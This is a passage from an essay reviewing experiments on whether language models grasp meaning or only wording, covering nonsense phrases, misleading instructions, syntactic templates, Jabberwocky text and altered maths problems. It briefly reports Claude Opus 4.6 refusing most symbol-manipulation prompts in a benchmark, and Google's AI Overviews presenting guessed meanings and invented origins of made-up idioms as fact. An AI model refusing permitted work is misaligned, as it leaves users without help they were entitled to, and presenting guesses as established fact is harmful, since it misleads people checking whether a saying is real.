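Researchers have also tested whether models and people judge the same phrases to be meaningful. Tal Golan and colleagues (2023) searched for pairs of sentences that two language models ranked in opposite orders, so that at least one model had to disagree with people. They asked 100 people which sentence of a pair they would be more likely to come across. People and GPT-2 both ranked "That is the narrative we have been sold" above "This is the week you have been dying", but BERT ranked the second sentence higher. Of the nine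 models tested, GPT-2 matched people's choices most closely, but every model made some choices that people found bizarre.

This was a clever way to find failures that ordinary sentences would hide. But it measures how likely people think a sentence is, and an unlikely sentence can still be sensible. The models tested were also base models or similar programs from before ChatGPT, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

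The Two Word Test comes closer to measuring whether a model can tell sense from nonsense. Nicholas Riccardi and colleagues (2024) used 1,768 pairs of nouns that 150 people had rated for meaningfulness, ranging from "baby boy" to "goat sky". GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro couldn't reliably separate the meaningful pairs from the nonsense, and tended to judge nonsense pairs meaningful. Claude 3 Opus did considerably better, but not as well as people.

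Because the model only has to give a rating, a high rating for nonsense can't be explained as an attempt to be helpful. A model that rates "goat sky" as meaningful has either misjudged the phrase or used a more generous standard than people do. The second explanation is plausible because English speakers constantly make new compounds. A reader who took "goat sky" to mean a sky full of goat-shaped clouds might give it a fairly high rating. The human ratings measure how much sense people usually make of two words on their own, rather than whether the words could mean something.

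Context can remove the oddness completely. In 2006 the psychologists Mante Nieuwland and Jos van Berkum played Dutch listeners a story about a peanut that danced and sang about a girl he had met. They recorded a brain response called the N400, which is usually larger when a word doesn't fit what came before. By the end of the story, "The peanut was in love" produced a smaller response than "The peanut was salted", although only the second could describe a real peanut. Likewise, the question about eating socks after meditating would make sense if it were about a video game in which characters regain their strength that way.

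*Finding Sense in Nonsense* (2026) tested how many of the sentences researchers use as nonsense still seem nonsensical when given a context. People and language models rated semantically odd sentences from five collections, both with and without a context. People considered most of the sentences odd at worst, and only a few truly nonsensical. Language models were good at writing contexts in which the odd ones made sense.

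That skill makes BullshitBench results harder to interpret. A chatbot that defines "fiduciary intensity" and works out how to score it is doing what a cooperative reader does with a strange phrase, and it needs some knowledge of company law to do so plausibly. But it misjudges the context. A lawyer reviewing a board resolution wants to know what the law is, and won't be helped by an explanation of how it would work if the invented concept were real.

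Models can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a meaningful remark as nonsense. *Drivelology* (2025) collected more than 1,200 examples in six languages of what it calls "nonsense with depth", such as a speaker who admires Che Guevara's anti-capitalism so much that he has bought all the merchandise. The remark is deliberately absurd, and its point is the contradiction between the speaker's beliefs and his shopping. Language models often mistook such remarks for shallow nonsense or gave explanations that missed the joke. If a chatbot became better at rejecting nonsense only by rejecting odd remarks more readily, it would probably do worse on these examples.

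### Google's explanations of invented idioms

In April 2025, people discovered that Google would explain sayings they had just made up. When they searched for an invented phrase followed by the word "meaning", AI Overviews, which puts a summary written by a language model above the search results, often treated the phrase as a real idiom. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which, according to Google, meant that you can't trick the same person twice.

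That interpretation is reasonable. Licking a badger sounds like something one might get away with once, and English has similar sayings, such as "Once bitten, twice shy". Many people would guess something similar. A program that only matched the words "lick" and "badger" with passages about animals probably wouldn't have produced it. The error was to present a guess as the established meaning of a saying that didn't exist. In other cases, Google's system also invented an origin for the phrase.

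A Google spokesperson told *Wired* that when people make nonsensical searches or searches with a false premise, its systems look for "the most relevant results based on the limited web content available". She said this was true of search in general, and that AI Overviews sometimes also appeared to try to provide helpful context. This explains why the problem was worst for invented phrases, since no web page could contradict the model, but not why users weren't simply told that the search had found no record of the saying.

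Searching Google for the meaning of a phrase implies that the phrase has one, but people also make such searches to find out whether a saying is real. They weren't asking a chatbot to play along with a joke. The model's ingenious explanation didn't help someone who had heard the saying about the badger and wondered if a friend had made it up. That person needed a short, honest answer.

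## Experiments that separate wording from meaning

A model that answers "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" may have used the meaning of the question or only its wording, since questions phrased this way usually ask for a country or region. Researchers can't tell which from ordinary questions, so they write prompts in which wording and meaning favour different answers. Nonsense questions do this too, but a chatbot may recognise the nonsense and answer anyway, as some did on BullshitBench. Many of the experiments below avoid this problem by using prompts whose meaning determines a definite right answer.

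### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2022) ran an influential early experiment in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". They wrote more than 30 prompts of five kinds to go with such pairs.

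| Kind of wording | What the model read between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | Nothing |

Most of the models then learned the task from between 4 and 256 examples with correct answers. Every model, from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), learned it as fast with the remark about bonito flakes as with a proper instruction. Most models did better with a proper instruction than with at least one of the misleading kinds, but GPT-3 did about equally well with all of them. Models usually did much worse with no instruction.

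Without examples, most models scored only slightly above chance. The exceptions were all T0 models, which had already been trained on hundreds of written instructions. The best of them, T0++, was right 78% of the time with both "Is that grammatically correct?" and "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%.

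The models were much more sensitive to the words they had to answer with than to the instructions. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22 percentage points higher when "yes" meant that the sentence followed than when "no" did. T0 often learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a clear instruction with "cat" and "dog". The models were therefore sensitive to how people use "yes" and "no".

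Webson and Pavlick concluded that the models did not use instructions as people do. The result for T0++ supports this, but the results after training are weaker evidence. Each training example came with the correct answer for the inference task, so a model that followed the instruction to identify sports news would have kept getting the answers wrong. A sensible person would also have learned to ignore the instruction.

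### What people do with the same instructions

The argument also assumed that irrelevant instructions would confuse people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They received 597 responses and excluded 93 people who finished suspiciously fast. Each person answered one test question, with no examples beforehand.

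For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers. According to one passage, a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The instruction was to say whether the passage shared a lot of words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but the answer to the inference task is no, because the sentence doesn't follow from the passage.

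People usually did what the instruction asked. T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, tended to do the inference task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, whatever the instruction asked. GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people but erratic. When one instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question, but all of GPT-4's answers fitted the inference task instead.

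Irrelevant instructions gave a different result. Webson and Pavlick had written that it was "difficult to imagine a human scoring 72%" when the only instruction was a complaint about Middle English inflections. In the later study, people scored 79% with that instruction, compared with 83% for T0++ and 75% for GPT-4. The later study used easier sentences, so the 72% and 79% aren't directly comparable, but people clearly could guess the task. Given two sentences and "Yes" and "No" buttons, they apparently assumed they were being asked whether the second sentence was true.

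A small pilot study with students supports the objection about training. One student was told to judge paraphrases but was marked on inference. The student soon switched to inference, and even noticed that the second sentence didn't have to cover everything in the first. People also look past the literal wording of an instruction when it doesn't seem to make sense. Other students, who received no marks, had to say whether sentences were grammatical. All the sentences were, so the students began to doubt that this was the real question, and some decided that "grammar" must include whether the sentence was true.

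### Telling a model not to do the usual thing

A more direct test is to give a familiar task with an unfamiliar instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, did this with five Qwen3.5 models of between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. They told the models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They then calculated

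failure rate = N(both) / N(usual)

N(usual) is the number of questions that a model answers correctly under the usual instruction. N(both) is how many of those it still answers the usual way when told not to. If a model gets 80 questions right and repeats 60 of those answers under the unusual instruction, its failure rate is 75%. The measure leaves out questions that the model gets wrong under the usual instruction, so it separates disobeying an instruction from lacking the knowledge to carry it out.

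On reading questions for middle-school pupils, the failure rate was 96% for the smallest model and 4% for the largest. On a set of school science questions, it fell from 80% to 0.5%. A model choosing at random among four options would pick the correct one 25% of the time, so the largest model must have worked out the correct option to avoid it so consistently. This is good evidence that it used the instruction's meaning.

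Larger models weren't always better at following the unusual instruction. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the ordinary answer instead of the doubled one more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did. Yet the larger model solved 97% of the problems under the usual instruction, and doubling a number is easy. Models of intermediate size were also the most sensitive to how the researchers phrased the unusual instruction.

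*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested more kinds of unusual instruction, with 1,012 questions in Chinese and English. Some asked for computer code without comments and others for deliberately wrong answers. Among the leading models of 2025, o3 scored 76 out of 100 in English and GPT-5 scored 74. Models that reasoned before replying generally did better. For example, a large Qwen3 model scored 54 with reasoning and 40 without.

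When asked for deliberately wrong answers, o3-mini scored 94 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0. DeepSeek-V3.1 presumably understood the word "wrong", but probably kept giving correct answers because its training had rewarded them so consistently. Webson and Pavlick had already warned that a model, like a person, may understand an instruction without following it.

### Sentence patterns and the five versions of a question

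Models may also respond to the grammatical structure of a sentence. A syntactic template is a recurring sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for instance, follows the template adverb, verb, name, verb. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models associate these templates with particular subjects, such as geography, and answer based on the template instead of the meaning.

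They explained their method with five versions of the question about Paris. The experiment used unfinished statements for the model to complete, so the table also shows the statements for one relation, between a place X and its country Y.

| Version | Illustration | Statement in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y |
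| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to Y |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under Y |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | … a fundamental association exists between X and Y |

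Every version except the paraphrase keeps the template. The antonym version is meant to reverse the meaning, and the disfluent version destroys it. Shaib and colleagues report that a trained model still answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

For the main experiment, they took pairs such as Catalonia and Spain from a collection of facts based on Wikipedia, and gave each relation, such as country, occupation or genre, its own template. They then trained OLMo-2, a family of models with openly available training data, on 21,606 examples, and tested the models on each relation with its own template and with templates from other relations. The table shows how often the 13-billion-parameter assistant model gave the expected answer.

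| Version | Relation's own template | Another relation's template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 94% | 40% |
| Synonym | 93% | 42% |
| Antonym | 93% | 56% |
| Disfluent | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |

The antonym statements scored as high as the synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues took as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But at least one of their antonyms is a poor test, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is, if anything, to be attached. A careful reader could think that the statement about countries means roughly the same as before, so it is unclear whether the model missed a reversal of meaning or the meaning hardly changed.

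The disfluent statements are a more serious problem for this conclusion. They have the same sequence of parts of speech as the originals, so a model that relied on the sequence alone should have completed them just as well. The 13-billion-parameter model got 13% right, and none of the six models got more than 28%. In Shaib and colleagues' guide to interpreting the results, high disfluent scores are a sign that a model relies on syntax. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore not a typical example. The antonym statement about countries keeps small words such as "is", "a" and "with", while the disfluent one keeps only "to", and the models may have depended on these words as much as on the template.

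Scores also fell sharply when a statement used another relation's template. The researchers had made the statements vague so that no word would give away the subject, which left the template as the only clue to which relation the model should complete. For example, the smaller 7-billion-parameter model had to continue "United Kingdom is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". The expected answer was London, because the pair came from the relation between countries and capitals. The model had learned during training to complete this template with a country, so it wrote "England", which is a good answer but was counted as an error.

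The experiment shows that a model will learn to depend on sentence patterns when nothing else in its training distinguishes the cases, but not that it will prefer them when the words provide better information, as they do in most real questions. The results also suggest some ability to go beyond the template. On paraphrases of a relation's own statement, the score rose from 53% for the 1-billion-parameter assistant model to 84% for the largest.

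### The same test on ordinary chatbots

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained themselves, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. In one task, the model had to label a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers didn't know which templates were in the models' training data, so for each tweet they treated the templates that led to a correct label as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. Then they reworded the instructions with synonyms and tested the models again.

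| Model | Synonym of a "familiar" template | Synonym of an "unfamiliar" template |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (7 billion parameters) | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

Most of these drops are large, but the method almost guarantees some drop. If a model labels a tweet correctly under one instruction and incorrectly under another, it will probably also do better with a close rewording of the first. The reason could be the template, a particular word, or the greater clarity of one instruction. So the test shows that wording affects these models' answers, but not that grammar is the cause.

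The samples also look small, because GPT-4o-mini's four scores with familiar templates on this task are all multiples of one eighth, allowing for rounding. OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models known to have trained on the data in question, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative.

One prompt quoted a tweet from someone planning to make some art and then play The Sims, and asked, "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive. The model labelled the tweet correctly but ignored the word "not", much as the smallest Qwen models chose the right option when told to choose a wrong one.

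### Is "France" a shortcut or a repair?

A reader would correct the typo in "Where is Paris lcoated?" and answer "France". They might give the same answer to "Where is Paris undefined?", since the writer could have picked the wrong word from a list. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is harder to correct. Most people would ask what it meant, although someone who had to reply with a single fact about Paris might well say "France". Shaib and colleagues had trained their models to complete facts, so the models were unlikely to give any other kind of reply.

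A model can give the same answer to a prompt whether it repairs the question or takes a shortcut from the template, but changing the words should distinguish the two. If it repairs questions, its answer should depend on what the remaining words suggest, so a garbled question about Paris that contains "eat" and "bakery" should produce the answer "croissants", whatever its grammar. If it takes the shortcut, it should answer "France" whenever the sentence has the shape of a geography question. Similarly, someone might type "not" by accident in the question about the tweet, but a model that always ignores the word isn't inferring what the user meant.

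Asking people the same garbled questions would help too. People could also guess the task from Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant instructions, which made those instructions less clear evidence against the models than they had seemed. Even if people did answer "France", a good assistant would add that it was guessing, so that someone who had meant to ask about the weather in Paris could correct it.

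### Recovering meaning from Jabberwocky text

The opposite approach is to remove the familiar words and see how much meaning a model can recover. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of a text's content words with invented ones but kept its grammar and function words, a method they named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They then asked a model to translate the altered text into normal English.

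One of the sentences is "He dwushed a ghanc zawk." Its grammar shows that a male did something to a thing, but not what he did or what the thing was. When the sentence appeared in a longer passage in the same style, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair". The surrounding sentences were also full of invented words, but together they narrowed the possible meanings. For example, someone "ghunged up" a "staught zawk" before sitting, and later moved a "zawk" again. A reader who compares many such clues may suspect that a zawk is a chair.

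In a harder version, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced every content word with "BLANK". They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a passage about federal law in the United States that began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini correctly wrote that federal law takes precedence over state law and that courts had stopped a state from enforcing a conflicting law. The original example was about labels on hearing aids, and Gemini wrote about warnings on cigarette packages instead. But it named the right state, Massachusetts, although the name didn't appear in the passage.

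Gemini may have memorized this passage, which would make its translation much less impressive. Or it may have associated the passage with cigarettes and named Massachusetts because, in 2001, the US Supreme Court ruled that federal law overrode some of the state's restrictions on cigarette advertising. In either case, the translation drew on knowledge of American law as well as on the passage's grammar.

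To guard against memorization, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used texts that could not have been in a model's training data. The passage about the chair came from an unpublished work. Another was a Reddit post that appeared on the day of the experiment. Its author had bought ontbijtspek, a kind of Dutch bacon, and asked whether people in the Netherlands eat it raw.

The model translated the Jabberwocky version of this post as a question about whether monosodium glutamate (MSG), a flavour enhancer, is safe to eat in the United States. It got the food and the country wrong but much of the story right. In both the original and the translation, the writer apologises for a basic question and explains that a couple bought the product because it was next to similar ones and tried some before reading the label. Searches in two places then gave conflicting advice.

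When the researchers put back the single word "Netherlands", the model wrote a question about whether smoked beef from a Dutch supermarket was safe to eat straight from the packet, which is much closer to the original. The one real word helped narrow down the many products that would fit the story. This suggests that the model combined the sentence structure with what it had learned about Dutch food.

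Most of the other evidence comes from 150 passages of 250 words each, taken from fiction, podcasts, films and television. For these, and for examples such as the legal passage and a football item from the sports network ESPN, the researchers used an OpenAI program to score how similar each translation was to the original. This guards against choosing only the best examples, but the scores are a rough measure and don't show whether a detail has changed, such as bacon becoming MSG. Some of the published passages may also have been in the models' training data.

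The model also made up details. Its post about MSG mentions a brand name and quotes a label, neither of which was in the original. Guessing was appropriate because the task was to translate the text as well as possible. If a user had typed the same invented words into a chatbot without asking for a translation, a confident answer about MSG would have been confabulation.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people can't read Jabberwocky text as well as these models can. If so, skill at this task is a poor measure of how well someone understands ordinary English. It is better evidence about what models learn from text, which must include far more than how often content words occur together.

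### The objection that this is still pattern matching

Critics can accept all of these results and still reply that the models are only matching patterns. Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a newsletter essay about the paper, argues that the passage about federal law kept its structure, which was enough to call up the right text. It adds that a human wrote each original, so the meaning came from the prompt. On this account, the model only transformed that meaning by calculating probabilities, which requires no thought.

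Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas agree that language models match patterns but deny that this makes them different from people. They draw on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who holds that speakers learn many patterns, from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket" to general ones such as the structure of "Lisa bought Mary a book". People who know the general pattern can tell a good deal about an unfamiliar verb in it. Similarly, a blurred word becomes clear once the rest of the sentence is visible.

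Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also argue that people's reasoning is less rule-like than it seems. Nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, but people still often mistook 798 for an odd one. When asked to pick out triangles, many left out those with three unequal sides. These examples show that people sometimes judge by resemblance even when they know the rule, but not that all thinking works this way. The two researchers themselves say that mathematics and science depend on tools such as notation and diagrams.

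The essay is right that success at this task doesn't prove that a model thinks. But the fact that a person wrote the prompt doesn't explain how the model got "chair" from "zawk", just as knowing that a person wrote a coded message doesn't explain how someone else broke the code. The word "pattern" covers both the habit of writing "time" after "once upon a" and the relation between federal and state law. Critics who say that models only match patterns need to say which patterns, because some are close to what other people mean by meaning.

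### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman and colleagues tried to exclude the simpler kinds of pattern. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English and gave no examples of the output, so the models had nothing to imitate. Text that followed the rules would look very unlike English. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo-2, the base model Llama 3, and Qwen3, which they ran both with and without reasoning before its reply.

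In the story tasks, the models had to write stories of about 20 sentences. The first prompt only asked for a story. The second included a list of letter pairs that are rare in English but asked for a story in ordinary English. The third included the same list, described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story in that language. If models merely tend to repeat whatever is in their prompt, the rare pairs should be about equally common in the stories from the second and third prompts. The table shows the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed explanations and other extra text.

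| Model | No list | List shown, English requested | New language requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

These models used the letter pairs clearly more often when told to use them than when merely shown them. The list still had a small effect when the instruction was to write ordinary English. Llama, for which only uncleaned text was available, did not use the pairs reliably more often when told to.

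In another pair of tasks, the models had to put an irrelevant second verb beside each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". One version of the prompt also said that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, whereas verbs that appear together in ordinary writing tend to be related. The researchers measured how similar the paired verbs were in meaning and found less similarity in every model when the prompt asked for unrelated verbs. The models were less consistent about adding the ending, and they marked fewer verbs correctly when the prompt included the extra requirement.

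The translation tasks had answer keys. In one, the models translated between two invented languages that used the same endings for different tenses:

| Ending | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | past | future |
| -jx | present | past |
| -kz | future | present |

A model that copied the ending "-qw" from one language to the other would turn the past into the future, so it had to change the ending to keep the meaning. This was one of about 15 requirements, which also covered vocabulary and word order. Every model came closer to the answer key than random strings of characters did. That is a low standard, because a model could beat random strings partly by reusing the right letters. Some models also produced exact matches, which are much harder to explain that way.

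In another translation task, models couldn't rely on familiar letters because the answers were mostly numbers and punctuation marks and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means the closest match to the answer key, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65 and occasionally got the whole answer right. GPT-4o scored only 0.06, although it had been among the better models on the other translation task, and OLMo-2 and Llama scored 0.

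### Why one clear success is enough

Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that at least some models sometimes use the content of an instruction. They chose this modest claim because they wanted to refute the strong form of the stochastic-parrot argument, which holds that superficial statistics explain everything a language model does. A single clear exception is enough to refute that argument, but it doesn't show how often models succeed or whether they would follow other rules.

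An exception counts only if the model didn't just recall the answer from its training. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts. The developers of GPT-4o and Qwen3 haven't published their full training data, so the search couldn't cover all the text those models were trained on. Still, it seems unlikely that a model had memorised so many translations into languages the researchers had just invented.

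The evidence is strongest for Qwen3 with reasoning and weakest for Llama, the only base model in the experiment. Zimmerman and colleagues say their results refute the strong claim even for base models, but the evidence from Llama comes mainly from the verb tasks and the easier translation task, where copied letters could have helped. The octopus argument concerned systems trained only to predict text, so a defender of it could reasonably ask for better evidence from base models. The paper also reports results for only seven of the 17 sets of prompts, with the rest to follow.

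### Why the experiments give different results

Shaib's and Zimmerman's experiments both tested GPT-4o and OLMo-2. Small changes in wording often altered how the models labelled a tweet, yet both could write a story in a language they knew only from a description. These results are compatible, because a model can use meaning and still be influenced by wording. Even in the story tasks, the rare letter pairs had a slight effect when the instruction gave the models no reason to use them. GPT-4o's translations also became much worse when the answers contained no familiar letters.

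The conditions of each experiment affected whether wording or meaning had more influence. Shaib and colleagues trained their OLMo-2 models on data in which the template was the only useful clue, so it isn't surprising that the models relied on it. The Jabberwocky passages gave a model many sentences that all had to fit one interpretation, whereas "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" gave it only four words. Model size also mattered, at least for Qwen3.5. The smallest model nearly always ignored the instruction even though it had some of the knowledge it needed, while the largest usually followed it.

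Webson and Pavlick's findings still describe the models they tested well, but not all later ones. They also held that a model must perform differently with good and bad instructions to count as understanding them, but people didn't perform differently when the instruction was irrelevant. The misleading instructions were a fairer test, since people followed them and the older models usually didn't. A normal answer to a garbled prompt is therefore good evidence against understanding only if people who understand the language would have answered differently.

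## What success and failure on tasks show about understanding

Teachers use exams to find out whether students understand a subject, and developers test language models similarly, often with the same questions. A model may score well because it understands the subject, because its training text contained the answers, or because the wording of the questions revealed them. Even if nobody suspects recall or accidental cues, an exam covers only a small part of a subject, and the examiner has to assume that a good score is some evidence of understanding the rest.

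### Why a short exam works for people

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is usually safe to assume that a person who answers test questions about a concept correctly understands it. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and examiners choose questions that reveal those misunderstandings. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

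The formal version starts with X, the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as definitions and possible examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, such that for every f in F:

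if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore has the right interpretation. But a language model's interpretation may not belong to F, so it could agree with f\* on every question in S and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after villages that were supposedly just façades. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. It then wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and answered correctly when asked whether they did.

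Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. Their formal result shows that this condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. An exam would also work if models made different mistakes from people, as long as the same questions exposed them. Researchers would still have to check that the questions do expose them, because a high score on the exam can't show this.

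### Defining a concept and using it

The researchers looked for Potemkin understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows the error rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly.

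| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rates for judging examples so that random guessing would score 1, so the overall figure of 0.55 means that the models misjudged about 28% of the examples. The other two columns are ordinary error rates.

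The argument assumes that people who can define these concepts would do much better, but the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. They offer examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but other tasks were probably hard for anyone. In one, the models had to spot biases in posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A psychology student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well miss it in a stranger's account of a family quarrel. Webson and Pavlick had also been sure how people would respond to irrelevant instructions, and a later experiment proved them wrong.

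A definition may also be a poor keystone, because students can memorize definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystones, which also required judging several examples correctly, and found only modest improvement. But they credited a model with understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right would pass that test only about 35% of the time.

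Another of their tests doesn't compare models with people. A model wrote an example of a concept, or deliberately wrote something that wasn't one, and later judged in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini 0.03. In a similar test, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then rejected its own answer. GPT-4o's score is good evidence that its grasp of these concepts was unstable, but o3-mini's score is too low for the problem to be common to all language models.

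### School problems with altered details

Researchers can test for recall by changing a familiar problem so that the published answer no longer fits. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with GSM8K, a popular collection of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. They turned 100 problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, perhaps because the models had seen the originals in training.

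The researchers also added remarks that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%, and one small model lost more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as evidence that language models match patterns from their training and cannot reason formally.

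Later work weakened both findings. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models on the changed names and numbers. Results on fifty versions of one problem are not independent, and once the analysis allowed for this, only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for four of the eight changes. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying larger numbers may still have understood the problem.

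*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new test of how irrelevant remarks affect accuracy. Apple hadn't released the original problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 again did much worse with the added remarks. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each remark was irrelevant, and approved only 117 of the problems. One rejected remark said that referees had later changed three of a basketball player's three-point baskets to two-pointers, which plausibly does affect his total. On the 117 approved problems, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

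This shows that many such remarks are ambiguous, but not that the original ones were. Few adults would subtract kiwis from a total because they are small. Using one language model to decide what might reasonably confuse another could also remove problems that expose a weakness the two share. That removal is less likely because the drop was still too small to distinguish from chance when a second model applied a looser standard and approved about 36% of the remarks.

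Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Many added the numbers and answered 36. They knew what a captain was, but had learned that the numbers in a school problem are meant to be used. A model trained on thousands of school problems could easily pick up the same habit.

Stronger models now cope with most alterations. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses the same 100 problems, distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, not in o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in 13 ways. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of only 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, largely because it refused most prompts that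 required it to manipulate symbols. Those refusals don't show that it couldn't follow the problems.

Changes in how a problem is presented can still lower leading models' success rates. Gemini solved 99% of one set when the text followed a horizontal "snake" pattern but 65% when the pattern was vertical. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that typing errors cut Gemini's success rate on one problem from 60% to 30%, and that rewording another cut GPT-5.2's from 100% to 60%. These are selected examples of large drops, so they don't show how often such changes matter.

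### Proofs that a computer can check

By late 2026 AI had settled mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve, which is hard to explain as recall. One was the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, the line through its poles stays where it is. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is true of every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, that is, whether each one maps some closed subspace other than {0} and the whole space into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that the answer is no. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), reported that the proof had passed a machine check.

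The check matters because a mathematical argument can sound right and be wrong. A reader may let "it clearly follows that" pass if the rest of the page seems competent. A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, however the prose reads. So neither the Eliza effect nor a reader's willingness to fill gaps can explain the success.

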